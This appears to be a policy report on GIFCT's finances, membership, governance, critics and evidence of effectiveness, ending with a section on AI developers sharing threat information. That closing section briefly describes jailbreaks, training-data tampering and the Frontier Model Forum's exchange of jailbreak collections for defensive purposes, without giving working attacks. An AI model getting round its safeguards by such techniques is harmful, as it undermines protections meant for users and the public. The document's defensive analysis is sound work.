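Member companies pay for the small staff that GIFCT's alerts and database depend on. The sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenues, and most of the money appears to come from the few large companies that also control the board. Critics object less to the cost than to the power this arrangement gives those companies over what other services remove.

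### What the joint work costs

In 2024 members contributed $3,207,500 and GIFCT spent $3,305,731, about $98,000 more. In 2025 GIFCT received $3,760,921 and spent $3,239,223, leaving a surplus of about $522,000. The 2025 income figure includes contributions from outside the membership, so it is not quite comparable with the 2024 figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $3,207,500 | $3,760,921 |
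| Total spending | $3,305,731 | $3,239,223 |
| – member support | $1,117,713 | $1,226,367 |
| – administration and operations | $967,692 | $879,937 |
| – academic research network | $489,000 | $391,669 |
| – events and outside engagement | $366,538 | $347,193 |
| – incident response and the database | $183,753 | $215,588 |
| – working groups | $119,960 | $115,642 |
| – fundraising | $61,074 | $62,827 |

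The research network is the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a programme at King's College London that publishes studies of how extremists use online services.

Incident response and the database, GIFCT's two best-known tools, accounted for less than 6 per cent of the spending in 2024 and less than 7 per cent in 2025. These figures probably understate what the tools cost, because staff who work on them may be counted under other headings. Administration includes some staff costs, and member support may include more. In 2025 GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 incidents of offline violence. Even if GIFCT had spent the whole $215,588 on salaries, it could have employed only a few people to handle them.

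The upper limit is about $2.3 million. This assumes that all 2024 spending on member support and administration went on the database and incident response, and adds the $183,753 listed separately. The real cost lies between those two figures.

GIFCT's 2024 budget worked out to about $100,000 for each of its 33 member platforms. GIFCT estimates that more than 5 billion people use its members' services every month, and its 2025 budget worked out to less than a tenth of a cent per person.

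None of this covers what members spend on their own services. A company that uses the database has to connect its upload system to it, compute hashes, pay people to review matches and handle appeals. Members also give staff time to GIFCT's board and working groups. GIFCT's accounts put no value on this work, so they show that the shared part is cheap but not what the industry spends in total on fighting terrorist content. Large platforms would need most of the reviewers and software even without GIFCT, and sharing the results adds little to their costs.

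### Who pays

GIFCT relied on its four founding companies for money until the end of 2021. It then asked other members to contribute too, and suggested amounts based on each company's revenue. The scale for 2024 had a "leadership level" of more than $750,000 and a general level below that, where contributions were voluntary.

GIFCT does not publish what each company gave, but at most four members can have paid the leadership level, because five payments of more than $750,000 would have exceeded $3.75 million, which is more than the total. If four did, the other 29 gave less than $207,500 between them, or about $7,000 each on average. If only three did, the other 30 could have given up to about $957,500, or roughly $32,000 each. These averages are rough because GIFCT counts some subsidiaries as separate members, and Instagram, for example, may not have paid separately from Meta.

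Even the leadership level is a small expense for a founder. Meta reported revenue of about $164 billion for 2024, or $750,000 roughly every two and a half minutes.

A small member could use the hashes, receive the alerts and pay little or nothing, which is a mild form of free riding. The founders had reason to tolerate this because another member costs GIFCT little and may remove copies that would otherwise reach the founders' own users, as Streamable's copy of the Buffalo video did.

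In 2025 GIFCT made membership dues compulsory to put its finances on a "more sustainable and equitable" footing. Contributions rose by 17 per cent that year, but GIFCT does not say how much of the increase came from dues. The requirement does not seem to have deterred companies, since seven joined in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

### What members must do, and what they need not

A company has to meet six conditions to join:

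- publish a policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity;
- be able to receive and act on users' reports and appeals;
- be willing to explore new technical means of countering terrorism;
- publish regular transparency reports;
- make a public commitment to human rights, in line with the UN's guiding principles for business;
- support the work of civil society organisations against terrorism and violent extremism.

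GIFCT used to rely on Tech Against Terrorism to prepare applicants. Discord and the email marketing company Mailchimp both went through its mentoring before joining in December 2020, according to GIFCT (2020). Since 2025 GIFCT's own staff have done this work free of charge. They advise an applicant on any condition it does not meet and arrange a review of its human rights commitments. GIFCT, the existing members and the board then confirm the company's membership.

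The conditions appear to change what some companies publish. During 2025, six platforms in the programme made a public commitment to human rights and three produced their first transparency report. This is modest evidence, because a company that wants to join may already have planned these steps, and a published policy does not show how well the company enforces it.

Members do not have to use the database, and an applicant can meet the technical condition by expressing interest in the database. At the end of 2025, 16 of the 39 members were neither using it nor connecting to it. All seven members that had joined that year were among the 16, which may be because connecting takes time, and so was Streamable, which had joined in 2024.

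Members that use the database do not have to remove the content it matches. The six conditions do not require them to contribute hashes or undergo an outside audit. A member's transparency report must include the number of items the company removed overall, but the company does not have to disclose how much terrorist material it found or what it did with matches from the database.

Light obligations make it easier to recruit companies with very different services. A travel marketplace such as Airbnb has less use for a store of propaganda videos than a video site does. But outsiders can learn little about a company's performance from its membership, although GIFCT promotes membership as a way of "enhancing a company's credibility" with policymakers and users. A company could gain that credibility mainly by publishing the right documents.

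### Who has joined and who has stayed out

GIFCT had four members when it was founded in 2017. Five more companies joined during 2023, bringing the total to 27 (GIFCT, 2024). It had 33 members at the end of 2024 and 39 a year later. By November 2026 it had 44 (GIFCT, 2026).

The membership totals overstate how many separate companies take part. Facebook, Instagram and Meta count as three members, Google and YouTube as two, Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub as three, and Amazon and Twitch as two. If each group counted once, the 39 members in 2025 would fall to 33 at most. Ghayda Hassan, who chaired GIFCT's advisory committee until 2025, wrote that she hoped the forum's new way of admitting members would help it expand "beyond subsidiary platforms".

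Some large services joined GIFCT late. TikTok and Snap, which runs Snapchat, became members only in 2025, although Snap had been one of the first companies to join the shared database, in 2017. Oath, another early participant, later became Yahoo, which joined GIFCT in 2024. TikTok and the audio service SoundCloud took part in GIFCT's working groups in 2024, before either was a member. Non-members could therefore influence the forum's work and learn from it, but they could not use its hashes.

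The newer members also broaden the kinds of service GIFCT covers. GIFCT's *Membership* page, as updated in September 2026, lists three companies that joined that year: the social network Bluesky, the audio service Spotify, and Linktree, which lets people gather links on a single page. Linktree is a useful addition because attack videos often spread through links.

The same page did not list Reddit, the video site Rumble or the message board 4chan. Among AI developers, Anthropic had joined and OpenAI had not. A company outside GIFCT may still detect terrorist material with its own tools or act on alerts from Tech Against Terrorism, but it cannot search for the hashes that members have pooled, and GIFCT cannot require it to meet any standard.

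A voluntary forum finds it hardest to recruit the services that most need to change. Companies that want to impress regulators and advertisers have a reason to join, but a discussion board that attracts users by removing very little has almost none. Compulsory dues make joining even less attractive. Hassan urged GIFCT to find ways of reaching platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation".

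### X's departure and the elected seats

The four founders originally held every seat on the Operating Board, which oversees GIFCT's work, provides its budget and decides when members may share hashes of an attacker's footage. Twitter's seat became a problem after Elon Musk bought the company, later renamed X, in 2022.

In August 2024 The Sunday Times reported that GIFCT members thought X's place on the board was damaging the forum's credibility. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility* repeated the report, which also described concern about Hamas content on X. Israel Hayom (2024) added that there had been unrest inside GIFCT since Musk took over X, because the platform had reduced its moderation and let anyone pay for a verification mark. Both outlets relied on The Sunday Times, so neither independently confirms its account.

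X lost or gave up its board seat some time after that report. By the time GIFCT published its 2024 annual report in 2025, only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube were on the board. X then left the forum altogether during 2025. GIFCT said X left the forum because it wanted to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts. This explanation is compatible with the earlier reports of tension, but those reports do not establish that the other members pushed X out.

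If The Sunday Times was right, members worried about whether X removed terrorist videos, and also feared that its conduct would reflect on them because it sat on the board of their joint organisation. A shared forum can therefore increase the damage one company does to its rivals' reputations as well as reduce it. The other members had no good option, because keeping X damaged their credibility, but when X left, it lost access to the database and the forum lost the company that had set up the exchange of alerts about links.

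The board had already begun to open itself to other companies. In the summer of 2024 it revised GIFCT's bylaws to create up to two seats, which the general membership fills by election each year. Members elected Discord and Twitch as the first holders, for 2026 (GIFCT, 2025). Both companies have direct experience of terrorist content from the Buffalo attack.

The three founders kept a majority over the two elected members. They have also kept the chair, which passed from Microsoft to YouTube and then to Meta between 2024 and 2026. In November 2026 GIFCT said it was opening another elected seat, and candidates presented themselves at the annual meeting. If all the seats are filled and each has one vote, the founders will hold three of six and will need at least one elected member's support to get a majority. That would change who controls the forum, although elected members are not necessarily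 small companies, since Amazon owns Twitch.

### The "content cartel" objection

In February 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek published the essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*. She used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or users without adequate oversight, and GIFCT was one of her main examples.

In an ordinary cartel, rivals agree on prices or output, and customers lose the benefits of competition. douek worried that platforms could do something similar to speech. When each service has its own rules, someone whose post is wrongly removed from one can usually publish it on another, but a shared list can repeat the mistake on every service that uses it.

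The essay also raised the problem that the largest companies' judgements are likely to shape the shared list, because those companies have the most staff and find the most material. Smaller services may then adopt those judgements because they cannot afford to make their own. A joint body can make the result look more legitimate than one company's decision, even though nobody independent has checked it. Once companies have built a system for one kind of content, governments and the public may press them to extend it to other kinds, where there is less agreement about what should be removed.

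douek did not conclude that platforms should stop cooperating. She accepted that harmful material moves between services and that small companies need help with it. Her argument was for openness and independent oversight, so that outsiders could judge whether a particular joint effort was justified.

Calling GIFCT a cartel is inaccurate in one respect. A cartel works by getting its members to do the same thing, which GIFCT does not require. X was able to leave and set its own policy. The founders also have little commercial reason to restrict the supply of terrorist videos.

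Her point about power is more persuasive. The founders provided most of the money, ran the board alone until 2026 and wrote the first inclusion criteria. GIFCT has also widened its scope in the way she feared, by repeatedly adding to those criteria. Each addition had a clear purpose and fairly narrow limits, so the growth is easier to defend, but outside checks are no less necessary.

The next extension may be the hardest to check. In 2025 a working group of investigators from member companies developed a non-disclosure agreement to let them exchange information other than hashes. GIFCT expects this to help with threats that span several services and has promised "appropriate guardrails" and consultation with human rights specialists. As with Digital Footprint Incidents, the information could concern people who have never posted terrorist material, and the agreement would make it hard for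 them to learn what the companies had exchanged.

### Secrecy and the role of governments

The fifteen organisations that wrote to GIFCT in July 2020 objected to secrecy as well as government participation. They wanted GIFCT to let outsiders learn more about what was in the database. GIFCT has since published its criteria and yearly totals, but outsiders still cannot inspect the database.

A few vetted researchers could audit the hash database by checking a random sample of hashes and publishing the error rate. Opening the database to everybody would be riskier, because someone who could test files against the hashes could keep editing a video until it no longer matched, and the hashes themselves might expose images of victims.

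Governments take part mainly through the Independent Advisory Committee, which GIFCT set up in 2020. Its first members included universities, foundations, the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate and START (GIFCT, 2020). START went on to lead the 2024 review of the inclusion criteria. GIFCT therefore chose reviewers from an organisation that had already advised it, though this does not discredit the review.

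GIFCT's *Governance* page lists several limits on government influence. Most of the committee's members must come from civil society, a term GIFCT uses broadly to include researchers, foundations and technical experts. A government can have a seat only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect human rights online, and no government official can chair the committee. The coalition requirement partly addresses the fear that repressive states would use GIFCT against their opponents.

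Six governments (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand), the European Union and the UN directorate hold eight of the committee's roughly 18 places. The Australian government also holds one of the two vice-chair posts. The United States agreed in 2019 to join but is not on the current list.

Government officials also sit in GIFCT's working groups, which in 2024 were reviewing the database and the incident procedures. They made up 23 per cent of the about 145 participants that year, and came from bodies including the FBI, the British Home Office and the Virginia State Police. About half of the participants came from civil society, including free-expression campaigners such as ARTICLE 19.

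None of these officials can order a member to remove anything, but critics worry that they may not need to. A company that faces regulation by a government has a reason to take that government's advice seriously. It would be easier to judge how often this happens if GIFCT recorded which changes officials proposed and which it adopted. Without such a record, the committee's rules are evidence that GIFCT has tried to limit government influence, but at most weak evidence that it has succeeded.

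The committee's power is also limited. Under its terms of reference, it advises the board, including through an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance (GIFCT, 2026). The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, which gives the companies influence over who evaluates them. The governance page links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 and to one response from the board.

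Jonathan Russell, who became chair in 2025, wrote in GIFCT's report for that year that the committee was "unanimous in its call for more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board. The wording is polite, but it suggests that the committee was dissatisfied with its influence.

### The human rights assessment and GIFCT's replies

GIFCT's most substantial answer to its early critics was to commission a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that advises companies on their social impact. BSR completed the assessment in 2021, using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them.

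The assessment led GIFCT to adopt a human rights policy. In it, GIFCT acknowledges that both the state's duty and the companies' responsibility are relevant to its work, because governments and companies both take part. GIFCT thereby concedes part of the critics' argument. It is a private body, but because officials are involved, people can reasonably ask whether states are meeting their own obligations through it.

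In its 2021 assessment, BSR also recommended that the board include companies other than the founders. The board made the necessary changes in 2024, and the first elected members took their seats in 2026. In its plans for 2026, GIFCT still described carrying out BSR's recommendations as unfinished work.

BSR continued to work with GIFCT after the assessment. In 2025 it helped GIFCT review five companies' human rights commitments and trained members' staff. GIFCT planned to take over this work in 2026 to give members more direct support. This may well be quicker for applicants, but GIFCT's staff, whose success depends partly on recruiting members, would then judge whether an applicant's commitments are good enough.

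GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025) invited new members to join the committee. According to GIFCT's list of news, a year later, on 2 October 2026, GIFCT and its board announced that they would change how they work with outside groups, and on 18 November they announced a new Independent Advisory Council. GIFCT described the purpose as a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model".

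More flexibility could help, for instance by letting the council bring in a specialist on Indonesian extremism after an attack in Jakarta. But it could also weaken scrutiny if it meant loosening the old committee's rules, which fixed a civil society majority, limited which governments could join and required a report every year. The council will address the complaint about secrecy only if its members can examine how companies use the database. Otherwise, even if they give better advice on policy, they will still rely on the companies' own account of the results.

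## Judging whether it works

GIFCT's published results are mostly counts of its own work, such as hashes stored and alerts issued. These counts don't measure how many copies of terrorist videos members blocked using the shared hashes. Judging the forum's effect requires knowing what happened to the material, the people who might have watched it and the users whose posts companies removed.

### Four outcomes and who can measure them

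A successful system would leave fewer copies for people to find, remove copies faster, reduce the number of viewers and cause few wrongful removals.

| Outcome | What to count | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Copies of known items that people can still find | Outside researchers, on public pages only |
| Faster removal | Time from upload to removal | The service, or researchers who keep checking the same links |
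| Fewer viewers | Views before removal, added up across services | Each service, for its own copies |
| Few wrongful removals | Removed posts that a careful second reviewer would restore | The service, or auditors who can see removed posts |

A company can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, one that deletes every match within seconds will limit copies and viewers but will also wrongly remove more content.

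Totals of blocked uploads mean little unless one knows how many copies users tried to post. A service that blocks 900 of 1,000 copies after one attack and 90 of 100 after another has performed equally well both times, although the first total is ten times as large. After Christchurch, Facebook reported blocking about 80 per cent of copies at upload, but this was a share of the copies it had found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

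Users' reports are a poor substitute. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) that users flagged more than 32 million YouTube videos in the six months to September 2021. Google told the regulator that its reviewers removed fewer than 2 per cent of them.

### What GIFCT counts

GIFCT's crisis response has three goals: to make platforms aware of attack material sooner, reduce the amount in circulation, and improve communication between companies, governments and civil society. The first two are directly measurable. But for 2025, GIFCT reported only the work done, including 14 activations and about 123,500 added hashes. Its chapters on hash sharing for 2024 and 2025 contain no counts of matches, removals or successful appeals.

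Members' own transparency reports do not have to supply these figures either.

The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group that wants governments to regulate the companies, complained about this gap when the database was much smaller. In *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, it objected that GIFCT kept announcing how many hashes it held but never how much content members had identified, removed or blocked with them. GIFCT's later reports describe the database's contents in far more detail, but the objection still applies.

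Even the size of the database is a doubtful sign of progress. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) put the number of distinct items at about 390,000, including 96,000 videos. A year later GIFCT counted 408,000 items, including 78,000 videos, and called this an increase of 38,000, although the published totals differ by only 18,000. Members had been removing hashes they no longer thought useful, so the fall of nearly a fifth in the number of videos may reflect a better database.

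Companies could supply the missing figures if they recorded where each hash came from. Google, for example, combines the GIFCT hashes it accepts with its own in one internal database. To report what sharing contributed, it would have to label the shared hashes and count their matches separately.

### Why member feedback says little about accuracy

The only published evidence on whether the hashes are correct comes from the members themselves. Members can record whether they think an item belongs in the database and whether its labels are right. At the end of 2024, about 2 per cent of hashes had such feedback, and GIFCT said the vast majority of it expressed agreement.

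GIFCT's fullest breakdown is from a year earlier, when about 45,000 hashes had feedback. Members disagreed about the labels on 5 per cent of these, or roughly 2,250. They disagreed about whether the item belonged in the database on less than 0.01 per cent, which would be fewer than five. GIFCT also reported that all were positive matches for terrorist or violent extremist content.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks. A company that adds a hash has to assert that the item meets the criteria, and GIFCT counts this assertion as the first response. The 45,000 hashes were those with at least two responses, one of which was always the submitting company's vote in favour.

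They are also an unrepresentative sample. Thorley explained that members can give feedback when they review content that a hash has matched. A hash that never matches anything gets no feedback, and a company that deletes matches automatically has no reviewer to give any. A busy reviewer who thinks a hash is wrong can ignore it.

Corrections can make the record look better than it was. If one member objects to a hash and the contributor removes it, the hash is no longer in the database when GIFCT calculates its year-end percentages, so those percentages would include only unresolved disagreements.

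Feedback also concerns the item itself, but many removals are wrongful because of who posted it and why. Members can therefore correctly agree about a hash that still leads to wrongful removals.

A much smaller random sample would be more informative than the 45,000 responses that members chose to give, which cannot be used to estimate the database's error rate. Suppose auditors drew 1,000 distinct items at random, looked at the original files and found that 20 did not meet the criteria. They could estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. In a database of 408,000 items, that would mean about 5,000 to 13,000 mistakes.

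GIFCT has tried to get more feedback. In March 2023, GIFCT and Meta held an event where 14 member companies learned to use the database, including its feedback tools. The share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 per cent at the end of 2025. GIFCT said in its 2024 report that it was still "identifying effective metrics to measure progress" in this work.

### What Australia's regulator found

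The regulator, eSafety, obtained information that GIFCT does not publish. On 18 March 2024 it sent legally enforceable questions to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X about how they dealt with terrorist material from April 2023 to February 2024. X challenged the demand in a tribunal, and the published report contains no answers from X. Telegram replied five months late. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the regulator fined Telegram A$957,780, and Telegram went to court instead of paying but dropped the case in November 2025.

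The table shows how the other services looked for known terrorist images and videos. Its last column covers everything their automated tools detected, including new material as well as hash matches.

| Service | Hash matching for known images and videos | Automated detections sent to human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Exact copies only | 86.4% |
| Google Drive | Shared files only | 96% |
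| Facebook | Exact and altered copies | 4.6% |
| Instagram | Exact and altered copies, except in encrypted messages | 3.4% |
| Reddit | Public and private forums | 66.5% |
| Telegram | Groups and channels, but not individual chats | 65% |
| WhatsApp | Content that users report, and some profile pictures | 100% |

eSafety did not verify the answers, and the percentages are not fully comparable. Those for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube cover only Australia, for example.

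The two largest contributors to GIFCT appear to use shared hashes very differently. Google said it imports every hash in the database and reviews whether matching content breaks its own rules. Meta said it updates its list from GIFCT's in near real time and either deletes a match automatically or sends it to a reviewer. Fewer than one in twenty of Facebook's automated detections went to a reviewer. GIFCT's account, in which a person checks each match, therefore seems to fit Google better than Meta. However, the Facebook figure covers all automated detections, and hash matches may be only a small part of them.

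The answers also showed that a member can leave much of the pooled material unused. YouTube's hash matching used only cryptographic hashes, so it could not use the perceptual hashes other members had shared. Google later added that YouTube had machine-learning software to catch altered copies, and that Drive had a tool to find partial matches in shared videos. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) therefore limited its criticism of exact matching to YouTube.

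YouTube also used only its own list to block links to terrorist material, although GIFCT offered members hashes of such links. Google checked images that users uploaded to its AI model Gemini against known child abuse material but not against known terrorist material, even though it already had GIFCT's hashes.

Telegram, which has never appeared on GIFCT's lists of database users, matched uploads only against items it had removed itself. It later said it also routinely reviewed hash databases compiled by Europol.

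eSafety also asked how long companies took to act on users' reports of terrorist material. The median was 4.2 hours for posts in Facebook's main feed and 15 hours for Telegram's groups and channels. It was 31.3 hours for Reddit's public forums and 59.5 hours for Threads, another Meta service. GIFCT members were therefore not consistently faster, but this is a weak test of the database. The companies measured the times differently, and a hash match ought to catch a copy before any user has to report it.

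### Surviving copies and movement elsewhere

More than five years after the Christchurch attack, recordings of it were still among the terrorist material Australians most often reported to eSafety. People could evidently still find the footage, even though members had added more hashes for this attack than for almost any other.

This does not show that the hashes failed, because eSafety did not say how many reports there were or which services people had seen the footage on. If most of the copies were on sites outside GIFCT, the problem would be the forum's reach, but if most were on Facebook or YouTube, it would be the matching. Australians may also be more likely to recognise and report this video than people farther from New Zealand. A yearly breakdown of the reports by service would be a useful measure and would take little work to publish.

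Monitoring in 2022 by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, GIFCT's own research programme, suggested that content in languages other than English and Arabic generally stayed online longer on large platforms, according to eSafety. A hash works equally well in any language, so the delay probably comes earlier, when somebody has to understand a new item and decide to hash it.

Removal on large services can also push material onto smaller ones. In a 2023 article that eSafety quotes, the British AI company Faculty wrote that terrorist groups knew their content could no longer last on the best-known platforms. It said they had spent the previous nine years spreading new propaganda through links to dozens of small platforms. That would date the change to about 2014, two years before the companies announced the shared database, so the database may have encouraged the move but could not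 have started it.

When copies move in this way, members' own counts can overstate the overall fall. If copies of a video on members' services fell from 1,000 to 400 while copies elsewhere rose from 200 to 500, members would report a fall of 60 per cent. The total would have fallen by only 25 per cent, from 1,200 to 900. The effect on viewers could be larger or smaller than that. Most small sites attract fewer people, but Streamable's copy of the Buffalo video drew a large audience.

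### The missing comparison

Knowing what the database achieved after an attack would require seeing what would have happened without it. Comparing different attacks is a poor substitute, because far more people want to copy some videos than others. Comparing years does not work well either, because the companies kept changing their own systems.

Some of those changes would have reduced the spread of attack videos with or without GIFCT. By early 2024 YouTube required users to verify a phone number and wait 24 hours before their first livestream. Users also needed at least 50 subscribers to livestream from a mobile device. Facebook temporarily barred people from livestreaming if they had broken its rules on dangerous organisations. Both companies used software to look for violence in live video.

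Other changes may have worked in the opposite direction. Between March and December 2023 Meta cut its trust and safety staff, excluding engineers and moderators, by 27.8 per cent and its contracted moderators by 10.6 per cent. If more terrorist videos had appeared on Facebook the following year, these cuts might have been the cause, even if the shared database had been working better.

A count of matches would not by itself show whether sharing works, because shared hashes overlap with a company's own. Suppose a service blocks 1,000 copies that match hashes from other members, but 700 of them also match hashes it made itself. Its own hashes would have missed the other 300. The shared database may also have helped with some of the 700 if its hashes arrived first, since even a few minutes matter during an attack.

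### How strong is the case?

Supporters' best evidence comes from small services. JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and images, had one employee when it connected to the database. A case study by GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism, which the Counter Extremism Project describes, found that connecting took about a month. Facebook supplied a developer and a handbook. Afterwards the site depended less on users' reports and government requests to find terrorist material.

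One person could never have found hundreds of thousands of propaganda items alone, so the shared hashes very likely caught some material that JustPaste.it would otherwise have missed. Larger members also report benefits. Twitch, for example, wrote in GIFCT's 2024 report that the information members exchange during attacks had helped it act faster, but this is a testimonial in GIFCT's own publication and includes no figures.

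The shared tools are also cheap, so the benefits do not have to be large to justify the expense.

Critics can reply that a cheap programme may still do little, since members need not use the database or act on its matches. It also can't be used to check encrypted messages. The companies have had the data needed to show a benefit since 2017. Their failure to publish it is a fair reason for suspicion, though fear of criticism for their errors might also explain it.

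The database very probably helps small services connected to it remove known propaganda. It probably adds less for Google and Meta, which find a lot of material themselves. The evidence does not show whether the database has reduced the total number of people who see terrorist videos, or how many legitimate posts it has led services to remove.

### A study that could answer more

Researchers could start by comparing services before and after they connect. They would take a fixed list of known videos, look for new copies on each service, and record how many were still online a day after someone posted them. A similar service that had not connected would show what else was changing at the time. The figures here are invented:

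| | Copies still online after a day, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that connects | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Similar service that does not | 55% | 45% | −10 points |

The second service improved by 10 points without the database, so the researchers would credit the database with the other 20.

Vimeo and Streamable are one real example. Both joined GIFCT in 2024, but at the end of 2025 only Vimeo was on the list of members using the database or connecting to it. Two video sites are too few for a firm conclusion, but GIFCT's lists suggest that seven services began connecting during 2024, including Dailymotion, Twitch and Yahoo. The main weakness of the comparison is that companies choose when to connect. A company may be hiring moderators at the same time, and the results of their work could then be mistaken for an effect of the database.

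Random assignment would solve that problem. When a new service connects, GIFCT could divide the existing items into ten random groups, keeping all the hashes of one item together, and the service could load one group a week. Each week, researchers would compare copies of items whose hashes the service had loaded with copies of items whose hashes it had not. The same staff and software would handle both, so a consistent difference would be the effect of the shared hashes. Some old propaganda would stay up for a few more weeks, but the service had no shared hashes before it connected. GIFCT could leave material from recent attacks out of the random groups and have the service load those hashes immediately.

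The same experiment could measure the harms. Independent reviewers would re-examine a random sample of the posts the service removed and count those it should have kept. Researchers would also search sites outside GIFCT for the same videos. If copies of the loaded items became more common there than copies of the waiting ones, the database would be pushing some of the material it removed onto those sites.

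Nobody could reasonably delay hashes during an attack to test whether sharing them helps. Members could instead record, for each copy they block, when a shared hash first matched it and when one of their own hashes would have.

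## Sharing threat information among AI developers

AI developers share more about weaknesses in their models than about the people who misuse them. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can tell its main rivals through a standing agreement. Developers have newer and much less developed arrangements for warning other companies about a user who seems to be planning violence.

### AI developers in GIFCT

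Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, joined GIFCT in 2025. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, but they were already members because of their other services. At the end of 2025, GIFCT counted five members offering AI services. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was still not on the member list in September 2026, and GIFCT announced no new AI developer in its *News* between late September and mid-November.

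A chatbot company can use the hash-sharing database when a user uploads a file. For example, if someone uploads a known attacker's manifesto as a PDF and asks for a translation, and the text matches a hash in the database, a reviewer has to judge whether the user is a supporter, a journalist or a student. The company could also check uploaded images, and add hashes of propaganda made with its model if the material met the inclusion criteria. These uses were mostly still possibilities at the end of 2025, when Anthropic was neither using the database nor connecting to it.

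Hashing is of little use for conversations, which make up most chatbot use. Two people who want help with the same kind of attack will word their questions differently, and the model will write a new answer each time. The conversations are also private, so there are usually no copies for other companies to find. A company that detects a threat in a conversation has learned about a person rather than a file. GIFCT's members can exchange some information other than hashes under the non-disclosure agreement they developed in 2025, but GIFCT has not said whether any of it has come from a chatbot company.

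### What GIFCT's working group on AI concluded

In December 2025 GIFCT (2025) published the conclusions of a working group on terrorists' use of AI. The list of participants in that year's three working groups includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI.

The group rated nine threats by likelihood and impact. These included looking up information about weapons or tactics, mass-producing propaganda and using chatbots that imitate extremists to win over isolated people. The group thought terrorists were less likely to use AI to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, but that such attacks would do more harm. It expected AI to speed up existing, low-tech methods rather than replace every step of planning an attack. The ratings are informed opinion, based partly on known cases and partly on the participants' judgement.

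The group named four recent attacks, in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and the Finnish town of Pirkkala, whose perpetrators had reportedly used AI for planning or ideas. GIFCT had activated its incident response for all except Las Vegas. The evidence that AI mattered is stronger for some attacks than for others. For Las Vegas, the group cited police statements that the bomber had used ChatGPT, but for New Orleans it cited a BBC article whose headline is about the attacker's Meta smart glasses.

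Its most useful point for information sharing is that an early warning sign of misuse is often something that looks harmless on its own, such as a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), or someone linking several models in sequence. If the models belong to different companies, each company sees only part of what the user is doing. Pooling information would help most in these cases.

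The group also described obstacles to cooperation. Small AI companies often lack the staff to take part, and privacy law limits what any company can share. Some models have few safeguards, which undermines the precautions other developers take. The group found little evidence on whether companies used existing safeguards enough or applied them too broadly.

GIFCT planned to build a portal where members could follow trends, share signs of threats and run the same test scenarios on different models. Later it hoped to trace how extremist campaigns move between services without identifying individual users. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* lists three groups for 2026, none of them devoted to AI. But the group on signals includes "user journey mapping", so part of the plan may continue there.

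### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, launched in July 2023, is an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but OpenAI also belong to GIFCT, directly or through their corporate group.

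The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as jailbreaks or ways of tampering with the data that developers train it on.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

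For example, Anthropic might discover wording that makes Claude ignore a safety rule. It could send the wording to OpenAI, which could then test ChatGPT against it, train the model to resist it or adjust its monitoring software. These are among nine permitted uses, which must all serve safety or security. OpenAI could not use the information simply to make a better product.

The restrictions protect the contributor's trade secrets and reduce the risk of breaking competition law, which limits what rivals may tell one another. They also make the exchange easier to join, since no company has to reveal how it builds its models. The forum limited the first stage to its own members. In February 2026 it announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it planned to test sharing with other companies, starting with developers of frontier models.

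Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. Before signing it, they tried out briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the agreement's first year, they exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. They also used it to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that can have a legitimate or dangerous purpose.

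The forum says this sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members. It gives no example of an attack that a shared warning stopped, and its updates don't include how many items members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. The forum could safely publish the number of jailbreaks shared and the median time to fix them, though publishing the jailbreaks themselves would be dangerous. As with GIFCT's database, outsiders can see that a channel exists and roughly what members share through it, but they can't tell how much it helps.

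The members may also use the forum to protect their businesses. The article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting the models' answers. If this second-hand account is right, the sharing served the companies' commercial interests directly, since each loses money when somebody copies its model cheaply.

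The forum's 2026 brief distinguishes sharing threat information from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government after something has gone wrong, and from incident response, in which the company contains the damage. It recommends that telling a rival about a problem should not automatically create a duty to tell the government, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, but without that duty several developers could know about a serious weakness before any regulator does.

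A user who describes a planned shooting to a chatbot does not clearly fit any of the three categories. The user may not have bypassed a safeguard or attacked the model, and the model may not have shown any unusual ability.

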